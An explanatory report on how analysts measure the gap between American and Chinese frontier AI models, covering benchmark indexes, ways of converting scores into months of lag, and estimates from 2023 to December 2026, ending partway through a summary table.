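# Is the gap between countries' frontier AI models narrowing because followers are catching up or because strong models are being held back?

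## What does it mean to say that one country's AI is months behind another's?

To compare countries in artificial intelligence, a research group or testing firm usually gives the best general-purpose model from each country the same tests and reports the gap between them. The United States has led these comparisons for years, with China second. People usually express the gap as a length of time, and published figures put China anywhere from about one month to about nine months behind. The figures differ partly because people use "months behind" to mean several different quantities.

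### Models, tests and chips

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability that anyone has reached by a given date. A model can therefore leave the frontier without changing, if newer models surpass it.

OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* gives a simplified account of how a developer makes a model. The developer builds a large computer, uses it to train the model to predict a very large body of data, and then applies further techniques to draw out the abilities the model has picked up. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used in the training and these further techniques, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations). According to the Chinese tech blogger 有机大橘子 (2026), in *测了两天，简单来说一说MiniMax M4吧*, Anthropic has said that most of its 2026 models took fewer than 10²⁶ FLOP.

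Computation on that scale needs many specialised processors, so a government can try to slow a rival by cutting off its supply. Chip controls are export rules that limit the sale or rental of advanced AI processors, and the sale or rental of the machines that make them, to a country. The main example is the American controls on China, which the US had tightened again by the time the Shanghai developer MiniMax launched its M4 model on 3 December 2026. MiniMax said its biggest constraint in building M4 was high-bandwidth memory, a component in short supply in China, according to Mediasat's *MiniMax Unveils M4 AI Model Built for Huawei Chips, Not Nvidia* (2026).

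A benchmark is a set of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. For example, FrontierCode 2.0, which the independent testing firm Artificial Analysis (2026) uses in its rankings, consists of 132 programming jobs in real open-source projects. The grade depends on whether a project's maintainer would accept the change. Arena, a popular ranking site, instead asks people to vote between answers without knowing which models wrote them. Some organisations also combine many benchmarks into a single score. The two that come up most are Artificial Analysis' Intelligence Index and the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) from the research group Epoch AI.

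An open-weight model is one whose parameters, the numbers learned in training, anyone can download and run. Customers can use a closed model only through its developer's service. The strongest Chinese models are mostly open-weight and the strongest American ones are closed, so writers often use the gap between open and closed models as a substitute for the gap between China and the United States. The substitute is rough because American developers also release open-weight models. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, found on 3 December that the best of these, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind the closed frontier, while the best Chinese open-weight model was 93 days behind.

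"Frontier" can also mean two things. The public frontier is the most capable models that ordinary customers can use at a given date, and the internal frontier is the most capable models that developers have trained, released or not. Outsiders rarely see the distance between the two. One glimpse came late in 2026, when OpenAI published a graph of its training progress. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, the blogger thezvi pointed out a further gap between GPT-6.2, OpenAI's newest public model, and its next internal one.

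Some of that distance is release delay, the time between when a developer has a model ready internally and when the public can use it. The best-known case is Anthropic's Mythos Preview. The pseudonymous analyst scaling01 (2026) notes in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* that Anthropic's employees had access to the model, possibly in an earlier version, from 24 February 2026, and that the company launched it on 7 April. That launch was limited, and the public still could not use the model in mid-July.

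A release restriction is any limit on who may use a finished model, whether the developer chose it or a government ordered it. PYMNTS's *Anthropic's Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* reports that OpenAI offers GPT-6 Cyber only to security customers it has approved. The Chinese developer MiniMax toned down the hacking skills of the public M4 and is keeping a more capable Cyber edition for security research bodies it has vetted, as Mediasat reports.

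### The developers

The American models in these comparisons come mostly from Anthropic (Claude, which includes Opus, Fable and Mythos), OpenAI (GPT) and Google DeepMind (Gemini). Meta and Elon Musk's SpaceXAI also reached the upper ranks in 2026.

Among the Chinese developers, Moonshot AI, a Beijing start-up, makes the Kimi models, and Z.ai, another start-up, makes the GLM series. DeepSeek shook the world's stock markets in January 2025 with R1, a model that rivalled American ones at a lower cost. Alibaba, the large technology company, makes Qwen.

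Europe, Japan and South Korea appear less often because their developers seldom reach the top of the rankings. All seven leading labs that Artificial Analysis (2026) listed in September were American or Chinese. Europe does have Mistral, a French company that released the weights of its Large 4 model in November, according to PYMNTS's *Open Models Crowd the Top as Kimi and Mistral Match the Frontier*.

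### Three answers from the same facts

Suppose country A leads and country B follows, each has released two models, and everyone accepts one test as a fair measure. The numbers are invented.

| Model | Released | Score |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | 1 March | 50 |
| B1 | 1 March | 38 |
| A2 | 1 September | 70 |
| B2 | 1 September | 50 |

How far behind is B on 1 September?

The score gap, the difference between the two countries' best models on the same day, is 20 points. Converting that to months requires an estimate of how fast scores rise. Epoch AI has done this for its own index, and in an older estimate it put the average shortfall of open-weight models at around 7 points, or three months.

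"Months behind" usually refers to the backward-looking lag, which is how long ago the leader reached the follower's current level. B2 scores 50, and A1 scored 50 on 1 March, so B is six months behind.

The forward-looking lag is a forecast of how long the follower will need to reach the leader's present level. B gained 12 points in six months, or two a month. If it keeps up that pace, it will make up the 20 points in ten months, by the following July.

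So it is accurate to say that B is 20 points, six months or ten months behind. These measures also change differently over time. If neither country releases anything until December, the score gap stays at 20 points while the backward-looking lag grows from six months to nine. Raschka's figures for Kimi K3.1 Pro, the Chinese model that was 93 days behind on 3 December, show the same effect. The lag was 64 days when Moonshot released the weights on 4 November, and it grew by another 29 days only because time passed.

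Now suppose that A finishes A2 on 1 September but keeps it in-house. Judged by public models, both countries score 50. The score gap is zero, and so is the forward-looking lag, because B has no stronger public model to catch up with. The backward-looking lag is still six months, because A1 still came out in March. A delay in releasing A1 would distort that figure. If A had finished A1 in January and held it back for two months, the public record would show a lag of six months when the real lag was eight.

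Forward-looking estimates of the gap depend on the date they are counted from. In July, scaling01 looked back and put Moonshot's newest model about five months behind on the ECI. It also forecast that Chinese developers would need roughly eight and a half to eleven months to match Mythos Preview, counting from that model's launch in April. Counted from mid-July, when scaling01 was writing, that forecast is between about five and eight months.

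Forecasts can also be wrong. Dborin's *Prediction* named 3 December 2026 as the day a frontier-level open model would come out. MiniMax happened to launch M4 that day and promised to release the weights within weeks, but M4 scores 47 on the Intelligence Index, against 65 for the leader, Claude Fable 5.2, according to Artificial Analysis' *MiniMax-M4*.

### The rise and fall of Kimi K3

Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026. The next day Artificial Analysis (2026) gave it 57 points and ranked it third in the world, behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Only three points separated first from third (Artificial Analysis, *Four frontier launches in eight days*, 2026). K3 was also the first Chinese model to top Arena's front-end coding ranking.

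American policymakers had taken comfort in estimates of a six-to-twelve-month lead, and Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* declared that lead gone. Some coverage was more cautious from the start. Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026) warned that early benchmarks might overstate how reliably K3 would do real work. RANE (2026), a risk-intelligence firm, added that the comparison left out Mythos because Anthropic had not released it to the public.

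By mid-September K3 had fallen six places to ninth. *As the world debates the risks of AI* (2026), an Associated Press report carried by ABC News, put it behind new models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and SpaceXAI. New rivals can lower a model's rank without the model getting any worse, but the index had also changed. On 4 September Artificial Analysis dropped a science test on which the best models were scoring close to the maximum, added two tests of office work, and doubled the weight of private test material to 40% of the index. The ranking alone doesn't show how many of the six places K3 lost to new rivals and how many to the new mix of tests.

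The same difficulty came back more sharply in October, when Artificial Analysis rebuilt its index again and gave most of the weight to private material. The leader was 3 points ahead of the best open-weight model on the old version and 12 points ahead on the new one, where that model, K3's successor Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 46. In November Claude Fable 5.2 raised the top score to 65, which put K3.1 Pro 19 points behind.

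Other November rankings also placed Chinese models well behind, though not always by the same margin. The highest Chinese entry in Arena's general ranking for 16 to 22 November was the July model, K3, in 22nd place, but Alibaba's new Qwen4-Max came ninth in front-end coding, according to IT之家's *AI 大模型周榜* (2026). On SuperCLUE, a Chinese benchmark, Google's Gemini 4 Argon scored 73.62 points and K3.1 Pro, the best Chinese model tested, scored 61.46, according to HK01's *最新AI模型排名出爐 Gemini力壓GPT登頂 DeepSeek跌出三甲* (2026). MiniMax concedes that M4 also lags well behind the best foreign models.

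There are two possible explanations for this sequence. Chinese developers may have come close in July before American developers pulled away. Or the gap may never have been as small as it looked, because the public comparison left out stronger American models that already existed. Which explanation is closer to the truth affects what to expect next and whether a narrow gap on a future leaderboard should alarm or reassure anyone.

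### Candidate explanations

People have offered four main explanations for the narrowing, and several could be true at once.

Perhaps the followers got better at building models relative to the leader, which shortened the real development lag. This is called technical convergence. One reason to expect some of it is that following may be easier than leading, because followers can already see from the frontier which direction to go in, as scaling01 remarks. NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before* reports that some observers took K3 as evidence that Chinese companies no longer just copy American systems.

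Another possible explanation for the narrower gap is that the leaders held back their strongest models. In July, scaling01 favoured this explanation, arguing that OpenAI and Anthropic had not released their most capable models because the law on releasing them was unsettled, given what such models can do in hacking and in work related to weapons of mass destruction. According to scaling01, nobody would have been talking about a catch-up if Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 had been public by then. Both models were publicly available by early September.

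A third possibility is copying through distillation, which means training one model on the outputs or judgments of a stronger one. Developers everywhere use distillation on their own models. On 8 September the FBI, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency accused Chinese developers of using it without permission to extract capabilities from leading American models. Beijing rejected the accusation and said that distillation is common practice in the industry, according to The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US*.

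Finally, the tests may be misleading. In July, K3 topped the front-end coding ranking with 1,679 points to Fable 5's 1,631. The Decoder's *Moonshot's Kimi K3 outperforms Fable 5 in frontend code* reported that K3 got about 39% right on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of expert-level mathematics problems, while some OpenAI and Anthropic models came close to 90%. These two results suggest very different gaps. Developers can also aim their training at the well-known public tests, which raises scores faster than ability. Artificial Analysis said it put more weight on private material partly to prevent this.

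## How are test scores turned into a number of months?

Analysts first combine each model's results on many benchmarks into a single score. They then convert those scores into a lag in months, usually the backward-looking one. Different choices at either step can change the result by a month or two for the same models.

### One score from many tests

No single benchmark can distinguish between models for long as they improve. OpenAI's o1 and o3 would both come close to full marks on WinoGrande, an older test of common sense, and two of the company's earliest models, GPT and GPT-2, would both score zero on FrontierMath, even though the later model in each pair is clearly more capable. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) uses these examples to explain why the method behind the ECI was needed. The method also had to handle missing data, since the 179 models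 and 38 benchmarks had only 1,324 scores between them, about a fifth of a full table.

Their solution borrows from item response theory, a set of statistical methods for comparing students who sat different exams. If students who took both paper A and paper B did worse on B, then B is harder, and a mark of 60% on it is worth more. The ECI treats models as the students and benchmarks as the exams. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the formula:

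expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−slope × (capability − difficulty)))

This is a logistic function, an S-shaped curve that runs from 0 to 1. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%, and the slope determines how fast the score rises around that point. Epoch AI compares two benchmarks with the same difficulty, 145.4. On ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles with a slope of 0.21, the expected score rises from 25% for a model with an ECI of 140 to 72% for a model with an ECI of 150. On WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks with a slope of 0.08, it rises only from 39% to 59%. ARC-AGI is therefore better at separating models near 145, but WeirdML is useful over a wider range, because a model needs to gain about 35 ECI points to go from 20% to 80% on it, compared with 13 on ARC-AGI.

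The curves can also be used in reverse, to estimate a model's ECI from its score. A score of 72% on ARC-AGI suggests an ECI of about 150, and 39% on WeirdML suggests about 140, so two models can be placed on the same scale even if they have taken no tests in common. An estimate from one result would be unreliable, so Epoch AI includes a model only if at least four of its results fall between 10% and 90%, where the curve is steep enough to be informative.

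The capabilities, difficulties and slopes are all unknown, so the software has to estimate them together. Ho and colleagues did this with least squares. Their program started with every capability and difficulty at 0 and every slope at 1, then adjusted them to minimize the sum of the squared differences between predicted and actual scores, plus a small penalty for extreme values. The estimates are least reliable for new and very hard benchmarks. When nearly every model scores close to zero, the scores all lie on the flat part of the curve, and Ho and colleagues think their method overestimated the difficulty of such tests.

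Epoch AI now uses Bayesian fitting, which gives a range of plausible values for each model instead of one best guess. It publishes the mean and a 90% interval. Both this method and the earlier one use only test scores, not a model's release date, country or training compute, so any rise in ECI scores over time comes from the test results.

Epoch AI has to set the scale by hand because different sets of scores can give the same predictions. The formula contains only the difference between capability and difficulty, so adding ten points to every capability and difficulty score would leave the predictions unchanged. Doubling all the scores and halving the slopes would also leave them unchanged. Epoch AI sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, at 130 and GPT-5, from August 2025, at 150, so one ECI point is a twentieth of the distance between them. According to Epoch AI, five points corresponded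 roughly to a doubling of a model's "time horizon" when the index launched. The evaluation group METR measures this horizon as the length of task, in human working time, that a model can complete half the time.

The biggest assumption is that one number can describe a model's ability. Ho and colleagues concede that it can't, and say they chose it for simplicity. Claude models beat their predicted scores on SWE-bench Verified, a coding test, and several fell short on GeoBench, which involves images. Google's Gemini models showed roughly the reverse pattern. Epoch AI also calculates separate scores for mathematics, software engineering and hacking, and a model might score 160 in mathematics but 155 overall. Still, the single number is informative. In the original work, it explained 85% of the variation in METR's time horizons (on a logarithmic scale), which were not used in the fitting.

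### Other ways to build a scale

The Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index is a weighted average of test results on a scale from 0 to 100. Artificial Analysis picks the tests and sets their weights. In July, according to scaling01, tests of agents and short coding problems made up 58% of the weight. Because the weights are fixed, a ten-point gain on an easy test counts as much as a ten-point gain on a hard test with the same weight, whereas in the ECI a test's influence depends on its estimated difficulty and slope. scaling01 considers the Artificial Analysis index a good guide to everyday usefulness but a poor measure of general ability.

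The two scales are similar enough that scaling01 could convert one into the other. A straight line fitted badly because an index with a floor and a ceiling squeezes scores together near both ends. Stretching the index with the inverse of the logistic function cut the average error by 37%. The conversion put Kimi K3 at 158.3 on the ECI. scaling01 then calculated the score directly from the benchmark results available in July and got 155.5. By 1 September, Epoch AI had K3 at 157.3. Epoch AI found that the ECI frontier had risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, so the 2.8 points between scaling01's two estimates amount to more than two months of progress.

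Arena turns people's votes for the outputs they prefer into points, using a rating system like the Elo system in chess. On the standard Elo scale, a lead of 400 points means odds of ten to one. If Arena's points follow that standard, K3's 48-point lead over Fable 5 in July's front-end coding ranking means voters would prefer K3 about 57% of the time. Such ratings have no upper limit, and the votes aren't checked against an answer key. Voters' preferences are a sensible test of a web page but a much weaker test of a mathematical proof. Epoch AI leaves Elo-style ratings out of the ECI because the ECI's formula needs scores between 0 and 1.

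CAISI (2026), the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, also uses item response theory, but applies it to single tasks instead of whole benchmarks. In its evaluation of the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro, it estimated a difficulty for every task and left out the slope, so a model's chance of success depends only on its capability minus the task's difficulty. The method also let CAISI estimate DeepSeek's score on a set of hacking challenges from its results on a sample of them.

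CAISI gives equal weight to five domains (hacking, software engineering, natural sciences, abstract reasoning and mathematics) and to each benchmark within a domain. A benchmark that is alone in its domain therefore counts three times as much as one that shares its domain with two others. These weights are an explicit judgment about what matters. The ECI doesn't assign weights by subject, but its balance still depends on which benchmarks happen to be in Epoch AI's collection.

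Each additional 200 points on CAISI's scale triples a model's odds of solving a given task, which is close to the Elo convention. GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800. That 460-point gap multiplies the odds by about 12.5, so on a task that DeepSeek's model solves half the time, GPT-5.5 should succeed about 93% of the time.

### From points to months

For each day, Epoch AI takes the best Chinese ECI score and finds the last day on which the leading American model was no better. The lag is the time between the two days. Because the scores are uncertain, Epoch AI treats models within one ECI point of each other as equal.

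Take 1 December 2025. The best Chinese model in Epoch AI's table at the time was Alibaba's Qwen3-Max, with 145.28 points. Each of these American models had set a new record when it came out:

| American model | Released | ECI | Lead over Qwen3-Max |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 25 March 2025 | 144.03 | −1.25 |
| o3 | 16 April 2025 | 146.76 | 1.48 |
| o3-pro | 10 June 2025 | 148.75 | 3.47 |
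| GPT-5 | 7 August 2025 | 150.00 | 4.72 |

With a tolerance of one point, an American model counts as better than Qwen3-Max only if it scores above 146.28. Gemini 2.5 Pro scores too low, but o3 qualifies, so American models passed Qwen3-Max's level on 16 April, 229 days (about seven and a half months) before 1 December.

Widening the tolerance to 1.5 points raises the threshold to 146.78, and o3 falls 0.02 points short. The first American model to reach it is o3-pro, which came out on 10 June, so the lag shrinks to 174 days, or about 5.7 months.

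Adding half a point of tolerance shortens the lag by 55 days, although a frontier that rises by 14 points a year gains half a point in about 13 days. The change is this large because the lag can only be measured from release dates. It stays at seven and a half months for any tolerance below 1.48 points, then drops all at once. The scores are far too imprecise to show which side of that threshold is right, since Epoch AI's uncertainty range for Qwen3-Max ran from 139.8 to 153.2.

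Refitting can have the same effect, because new results can shift the scores of old models, even those whose own results have not changed. In the scores that Epoch AI used on 1 September 2026, DeepSeek-V3.2 replaced Qwen3-Max as the best Chinese model on 1 December 2025, the day DeepSeek-V3.2 came out. It had 146.47 points, and o3 was less than one point ahead at 147.06. Under the ordinary one-point rule, the count therefore starts from o3-pro, which gives a lag of 5.7 months. But o3-pro was only 1.04 points ahead of DeepSeek-V3.2. If o3-pro's score had been 0.05 lower, the count would have started from GPT-5 and given a lag of 3.8 months.

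A follower's score almost never exactly equals a leader's, so scaling01 reports the lag as a range. It counts the shortest plausible lag from the release of the American model that scored just above the Chinese one, and the longest from the release of the American model just below. Kimi K3, in July 2026, scored between GPT-5.4 Pro and GPT-5.3 Codex, which had come out 4.4 and 5.3 months earlier. Qwen3-Max, on 1 December 2025, scored between o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which gives a range of 7.5 to 8.2 months.

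The bracket can be much wider than that. DeepSeek's R1, released on 20 January 2025, scored 139.3, between OpenAI's o1-mini (136.4, September 2024) and o1 (142.3, 17 December 2024). Read literally, Epoch AI's rule is to count from o1, which gives a lag of about one month. But Epoch AI gives four months as the smallest gap since 2023. Counting from o1-mini gives 4.3 months, so the low end of the published range may be based on o1-mini.

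### Why the lag creeps up and then drops

The lag grows by a day every day until a stronger Chinese model comes out. The starting date of the count can then leap forward to a later American release, and the lag drops overnight. Applying the one-point rule to Epoch AI's scores from September 2026 gives three such drops in under five months:

| Chinese model | Released | Lag the day before | Lag on release |
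|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 6 November 2025 | 6.7 months | 4.9 months |
| Kimi K2.5 | 27 January 2026 | 7.6 months | 5.7 months |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 31 March 2026 | 7.7 months | 4.4 months |

The size of a drop in the lag is a poor measure of how much better the new model is. Qwen 3.6 Plus scored only 1.15 points more than Kimi K2.5, yet it cut the lag by more than three months. Because it came within a point of both GPT-5 and GPT-5 Pro, the starting date for the lag moved from August to November 2025.

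An American release does not immediately change the lag. When GPT-5.2 Pro raised the frontier by two points in December 2025, the score gap widened at once, but the lag stayed the same because American models had passed the best Chinese model's score months before. The release date of GPT-5.2 Pro will affect the lag only when a Chinese model gets close to its score.

The lag is likely to be near its lowest in the week of a big Chinese launch, which is when most people ask about it. Epoch AI evens this out by averaging the lag over every day in the period.

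### Comparing trend lines

CAISI and scaling01 also smooth out the jumps by drawing a line through each country's record-setting models and measuring the distance between the lines. If both lines are straight, the arithmetic is simple:

backward-looking lag = score gap ÷ leader's rate of progress

forward-looking lag = score gap ÷ follower's rate of progress

So the two lags are equal only if both countries are improving at the same speed. If the follower improves more slowly, catching up will take longer than the backward-looking lag.

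A trend line can give a different lag from the daily rule, even with the same scores. Epoch AI's trend line for the frontier reached DeepSeek-V3.2's score in early May 2025, which makes the lag on 1 December 6.9 months, compared with 5.7 by the daily rule. In July, scaling01's two trend lines were 6.1 months apart on the ECI, longer than the 4.4 to 5.3 months for K3 alone. The Chinese line is based on earlier models as well as K3, so one strong release moves the line only part of the way to its own score.

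scaling01 prefers trend lines because they treat both countries alike and show whether the gap is growing or shrinking. The drawback is that a line can hide a real change of pace. Epoch AI found a large one in September 2024, when OpenAI introduced the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. The frontier for earlier kinds of model had risen by 6 points a year, and the frontier for reasoning models has risen by 14. An eight-point gap is sixteen months of progress at the old rate and about seven at the new one.

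Forecasts depend even more on the choice of line. In scaling01's forecast for matching Mythos Preview, the eleven-month figure came from the line for China as a whole, and the shorter figures from separate lines for Moonshot and Z.ai, which had been improving faster. As scaling01 acknowledges, picking the two fastest developers after the fact favours companies that may just have been lucky.

### When does a tie count as catching up?

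For its study of open-weight models from January to May 2026, Epoch AI replaced the fixed tolerance with a statistical test. It used bootstrapping, which means it drew random samples from its benchmark scores, with some scores repeated and others left out, and refitted the ECI to each sample. This shows how much the results depend on which scores happened to be in the data. Epoch AI counted an open model as level with an earlier frontier model if the open model scored higher in at least 5% of the samples.

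By this rule, open models were four months behind on average. When Epoch AI required the open model's central score to be strictly higher, the average rose to six months. The average score gap over the same period was 8 points, which would be about seven months of progress at 14 points a year.

The 5% rule favors the follower, especially when the evidence is thin. If an open model scores three points less than a closed one and the standard error of that difference is two points, the open model will come out ahead in about 7% of the samples and count as level. If further testing finds the same difference but cuts the standard error to one point, the open model will come out ahead in about 0.1% of the samples and count as behind. The measured lag would then get longer although neither model had changed. The stricter rule avoids this, but under it a model can miss a tie by a hundredth of a point.

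## What do the estimates show, from 2023 to the end of 2026?

On broad sets of tests, the best Chinese models went from more than a year behind in early 2024 to about four months behind in early 2025. Since then, most estimates have been between four and eight months. The lowest estimates, from one popular index in July 2026, put China five to seven weeks behind.

### 2023 to 2025

The longest series comparing American and Chinese models comes from Epoch AI, which published it in early 2026. Its ECI scores go back to January 2023. American models held the top score throughout. Chinese models were seven months behind on average, and the lag ranged from four to 14 months.

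The 14-month lag comes from GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023 and no Chinese model surpassed until May 2024. The early scores are rough. Epoch AI's 90% interval for the first GPT-4 runs from 118.6 to 130.4, a range equal to about two years of progress at the pace of the time. After May 2024, the lag fell quickly, and it was probably at its four-month low when DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025.

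The Artificial Analysis index also shows a sudden change. For each open-weight model that set a new record for open models, yaroslavvb's *How far behind is open-source AI?* measures the time since the first closed model with the same score. The widest gap was 9.8 months, for DeepSeek V3 in December 2024, a month before R1. *How far behind are open models?*, which uses 17 benchmarks, also finds the smallest gap in the period it covers around R1's release. It finds open models four to six months behind on public tests and eight to ten months behind on private ones.

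The US government's first comparisons gave scores but did not estimate the time lag between the two countries' models. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* describes a September 2025 test of three DeepSeek models and four American ones on 19 benchmarks. The best American model solved over 20% more of the software engineering and hacking tasks than the best DeepSeek model.

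Two months later CAISI (2025) tested Kimi K2 Thinking and found it the most capable Chinese model to date, but only a modest improvement on DeepSeek V3.1. It scored 93.1% on a set of competition mathematics problems, slightly above GPT-5. On Cybench, a set of hacking challenges, it scored 40%, against 73.5% for GPT-5 and 46.9% for Anthropic's Opus 4. It also trailed Opus 4 on the other hacking benchmark and on a software engineering benchmark. Opus 4 had come out five and a half months before K2 Thinking, so the lag on these three benchmarks was more than five and a half months.

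### January to June 2026

Stanford University's AI Index 2026 put the gap between the top American and Chinese models on Arena at 2.7% in March. A percentage is an odd measure of this gap because the zero point of Arena ratings is arbitrary. Adding 1,000 points to every rating would shrink the percentage without changing the predicted votes. If the top rating was about 1,500, the gap was roughly 40 points, and voters would choose the American model over the Chinese one about 56% of the time.

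That spring Lyptus Research estimated that open models were about 5.7 months behind closed models in hacking, The Decoder reported. Lyptus used 291 tasks to measure how long a task each model could handle, based on the time it would take a human. That length had been doubling every 5.7 months since 2024, so open models could handle hacking tasks about half as long as closed models could.

On 1 May, CAISI published its first estimate of the gap measured in months, which put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the American frontier, at roughly the level of GPT-5. CAISI ran nine benchmarks in five domains and fitted its trend lines to results from 16 benchmarks and 35 models. The gap varied widely between tests. DeepSeek's model solved 96% or 97% of the problems on each of the three mathematics tests, close to GPT-5.5's results. On PortBench, a private test of translating software from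 one programming language to another, it scored 44% to GPT-5.5's 78%. CAISI gives the model an overall score of 800, plus or minus 28 points, but gives no range for the eight-month estimate.

Other tests put DeepSeek V4 Pro about two months behind, rather than eight. On the Artificial Analysis index it matched Claude Sonnet 4.6, which was 2.2 months older, and yaroslavvb lists this as the smallest gap on record up to June. The benchmarks DeepSeek itself chose also suggested a lag of about two months.

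At the end of May 2026, Epoch AI published an estimated average lag of four months for open models, and a 90% interval of 7 to 11 points for the score gap. Its October 2025 estimate of the lag was three months, so there was no sign of narrowing.

### GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3

Z.ai released GLM-5.2 on 16 June. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found its overall ability similar to that of GPT-5.2, from December 2025, which makes the lag about six months. The lag for DeepSeek V4 Pro was eight months, but the difference may reflect a change in CAISI's tests. The July assessment of GLM-5.2 left out abstract reasoning, on which DeepSeek V4 Pro had scored 46% to GPT-5.5's 79%. On PortBench, GLM-5.2 scored about the same as DeepSeek V4 Pro.

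In hacking, CAISI placed GLM-5.2 level with Claude Opus 4.6, which was about four months older. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute, reports a similar result on 70 short hacking tasks. In the institute's longer tests, where a model has to attack a simulated company network in many steps, GLM-5.2 got only as far as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older.

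UK AISI therefore gives a range of four to seven months, down from six to ten months for open models released between January and September 2025. This is some of the better evidence for a real narrowing, because the institute chose the 70 tasks to compare models over time, but it covers only hacking. The institute also warns that the result does not predict whether open models will match the large jumps Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April.

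The lowest estimates so far came with Kimi K3, released a month after GLM-5.2. scaling01 put it 1.2 to 1.6 months behind on the Artificial Analysis index. The two ends of that range are the ages of two American models when K3 launched, 37 days for Claude Fable 5 and 49 days for Claude Opus 4.8. Artificial Analysis (2026) considered K3 comparable to Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. The trend lines for the two countries on this index were further apart, at 2.9 months.

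Some press coverage gave an even smaller gap. The headline of Flanders-China's *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S* put it at a couple of weeks, and the article cited Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, who argued that China had caught up. The only leading American model launched in the couple of weeks before K3 was GPT-5.6 Sol, which came out a week earlier and scored higher than K3.

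On the ECI, scaling01's estimated lag of 4.4 to 5.3 months doesn't include the uncertainty in K3's score, which had a 90% interval of 153.9 to 158.2. The bottom of that interval is about level with GPT-5.2 in Epoch AI's May scores, and the top is about level with GPT-5.5. When K3 came out, GPT-5.2 was seven months old and GPT-5.5 was three months old. Epoch AI later scored K3 almost two points higher than scaling01 had, which would probably shorten the lag.

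The forecast lag was longer. scaling01 forecast that China would match Mythos Preview after 11 months, by 7 March 2027, with a 90% range of about 9 to 14 months. The forecast depends on a converted score for Mythos Preview, because Anthropic had published results only on its own version of the ECI.

K3 was much further behind in hacking than its overall ranking suggested. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that K3 completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps in a simulated network attack, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models. In a separate test with 41 software flaws, the best American models ran code of their choice on the target in about 20 cases, while K3 did so in none. The two institutes could run only a few tests and did not estimate the lag in months.

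### Catch-up times in three eras

The research firm SemiAnalysis makes the strongest claim that the gap has narrowed over the long term. In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) argue that no single set of benchmarks can cover the whole period, because developers train towards each benchmark until scores reach the maximum and people lose interest in it. They therefore divide the period into three eras, each with its own tests. They scale each benchmark so that the best result in the era is 100, and average the scores. Then they measure how long open models took to catch up with the closed model that began the era.

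In the first era, early scaling (2022 to 2024), open models took nearly 17 months to catch up with GPT-3.5 Turbo, which became available to developers in March 2023. Meta's Llama-2-70B scored 39.9 against GPT-3.5 Turbo's 75.7, and open models did not close that gap until Llama-3.1-405B in July 2024. OpenAI's o1-preview began the reasoning era in September 2024, and an updated version of DeepSeek's R1 caught up 8.5 months later, in May 2025.

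The third era is about agents, models that carry out long tasks with tools such as a web browser. Cloutier and colleagues date its start to Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025. Kimi K2.6 passed that model after 4.8 months, and GLM-5.2 passed GPT-5.2 after six months.

They conclude that the catch-up time halves with each era. The result for Opus 4.5 fits that well, but for GPT-5.2, the stronger of the two models on their own tests, the time fell from 8.5 months to six, which is less than a third. The trend is based on three eras, and the result changes with the choice of starting model.

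The measure also differs from the current lag. When GLM-5.2 passed GPT-5.2 in June 2026, American developers had already released GPT-5.5, Opus 4.8 and Fable 5. The models that closed the gap in the first era were American, so the fall from 17 months to 8.5 partly reflects a change in who was catching up.

Their explanation for the pattern may be more useful than the halving. A leading developer makes an advance and pulls ahead, then the others work out what it did and copy it, until the next advance. If so, the gap should widen and narrow in cycles, and a small gap late in one era is a poor guide to the gap in the next.

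### September to December 2026

The autumn estimates of the gap were higher than July's. On 16 October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put Z.ai's GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind the closed frontier on a version of the ECI for hacking. In September, Epoch AI had found open models about seven months behind on a much narrower test, which used 60 photographs of IKEA furniture at various stages of assembly.

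In late November, Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* described Epoch AI's hacking result as a six-to-seven-month gap in intelligence between GLM-5.3 and Claude Opus 5.5. Epoch AI had measured only hacking, and had compared GLM-5.3 with the level that closed frontier models had reached six to seven months earlier.

The figure of up to nine months comes from the same article. Tom's Hardware started from a September estimate by Mozilla, the developer of the Firefox browser, that open models were three to six months behind. It suggested that the gap could widen to nine months if tighter controls on chip rental and new defences against distillation cut off Chinese developers' access to chips and to American models' outputs. This is a forecast, and the article gives no calculation for it.

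The most recent figure is Raschka's 93 days, or about three months, for Kimi K3.1 Pro on 3 December.

### The estimates together

The table gives backward-looking lags unless it says otherwise.

| Period or date | Source | Comparison | Result | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023–2025 | Epoch AI | US and China, ECI | 7 months on average, range 4–14 | Early scores are very uncertain |
| January 2023–October 2025 | Epoch AI | Open and closed, ECI | 3 months, about 7 points | Includes American open models |
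| 2023–2026 | Cloutier and colleagues | Open and closed, three eras | About 17, then 8.5, then 4.8–6 months | Few cases, different tests in each era |
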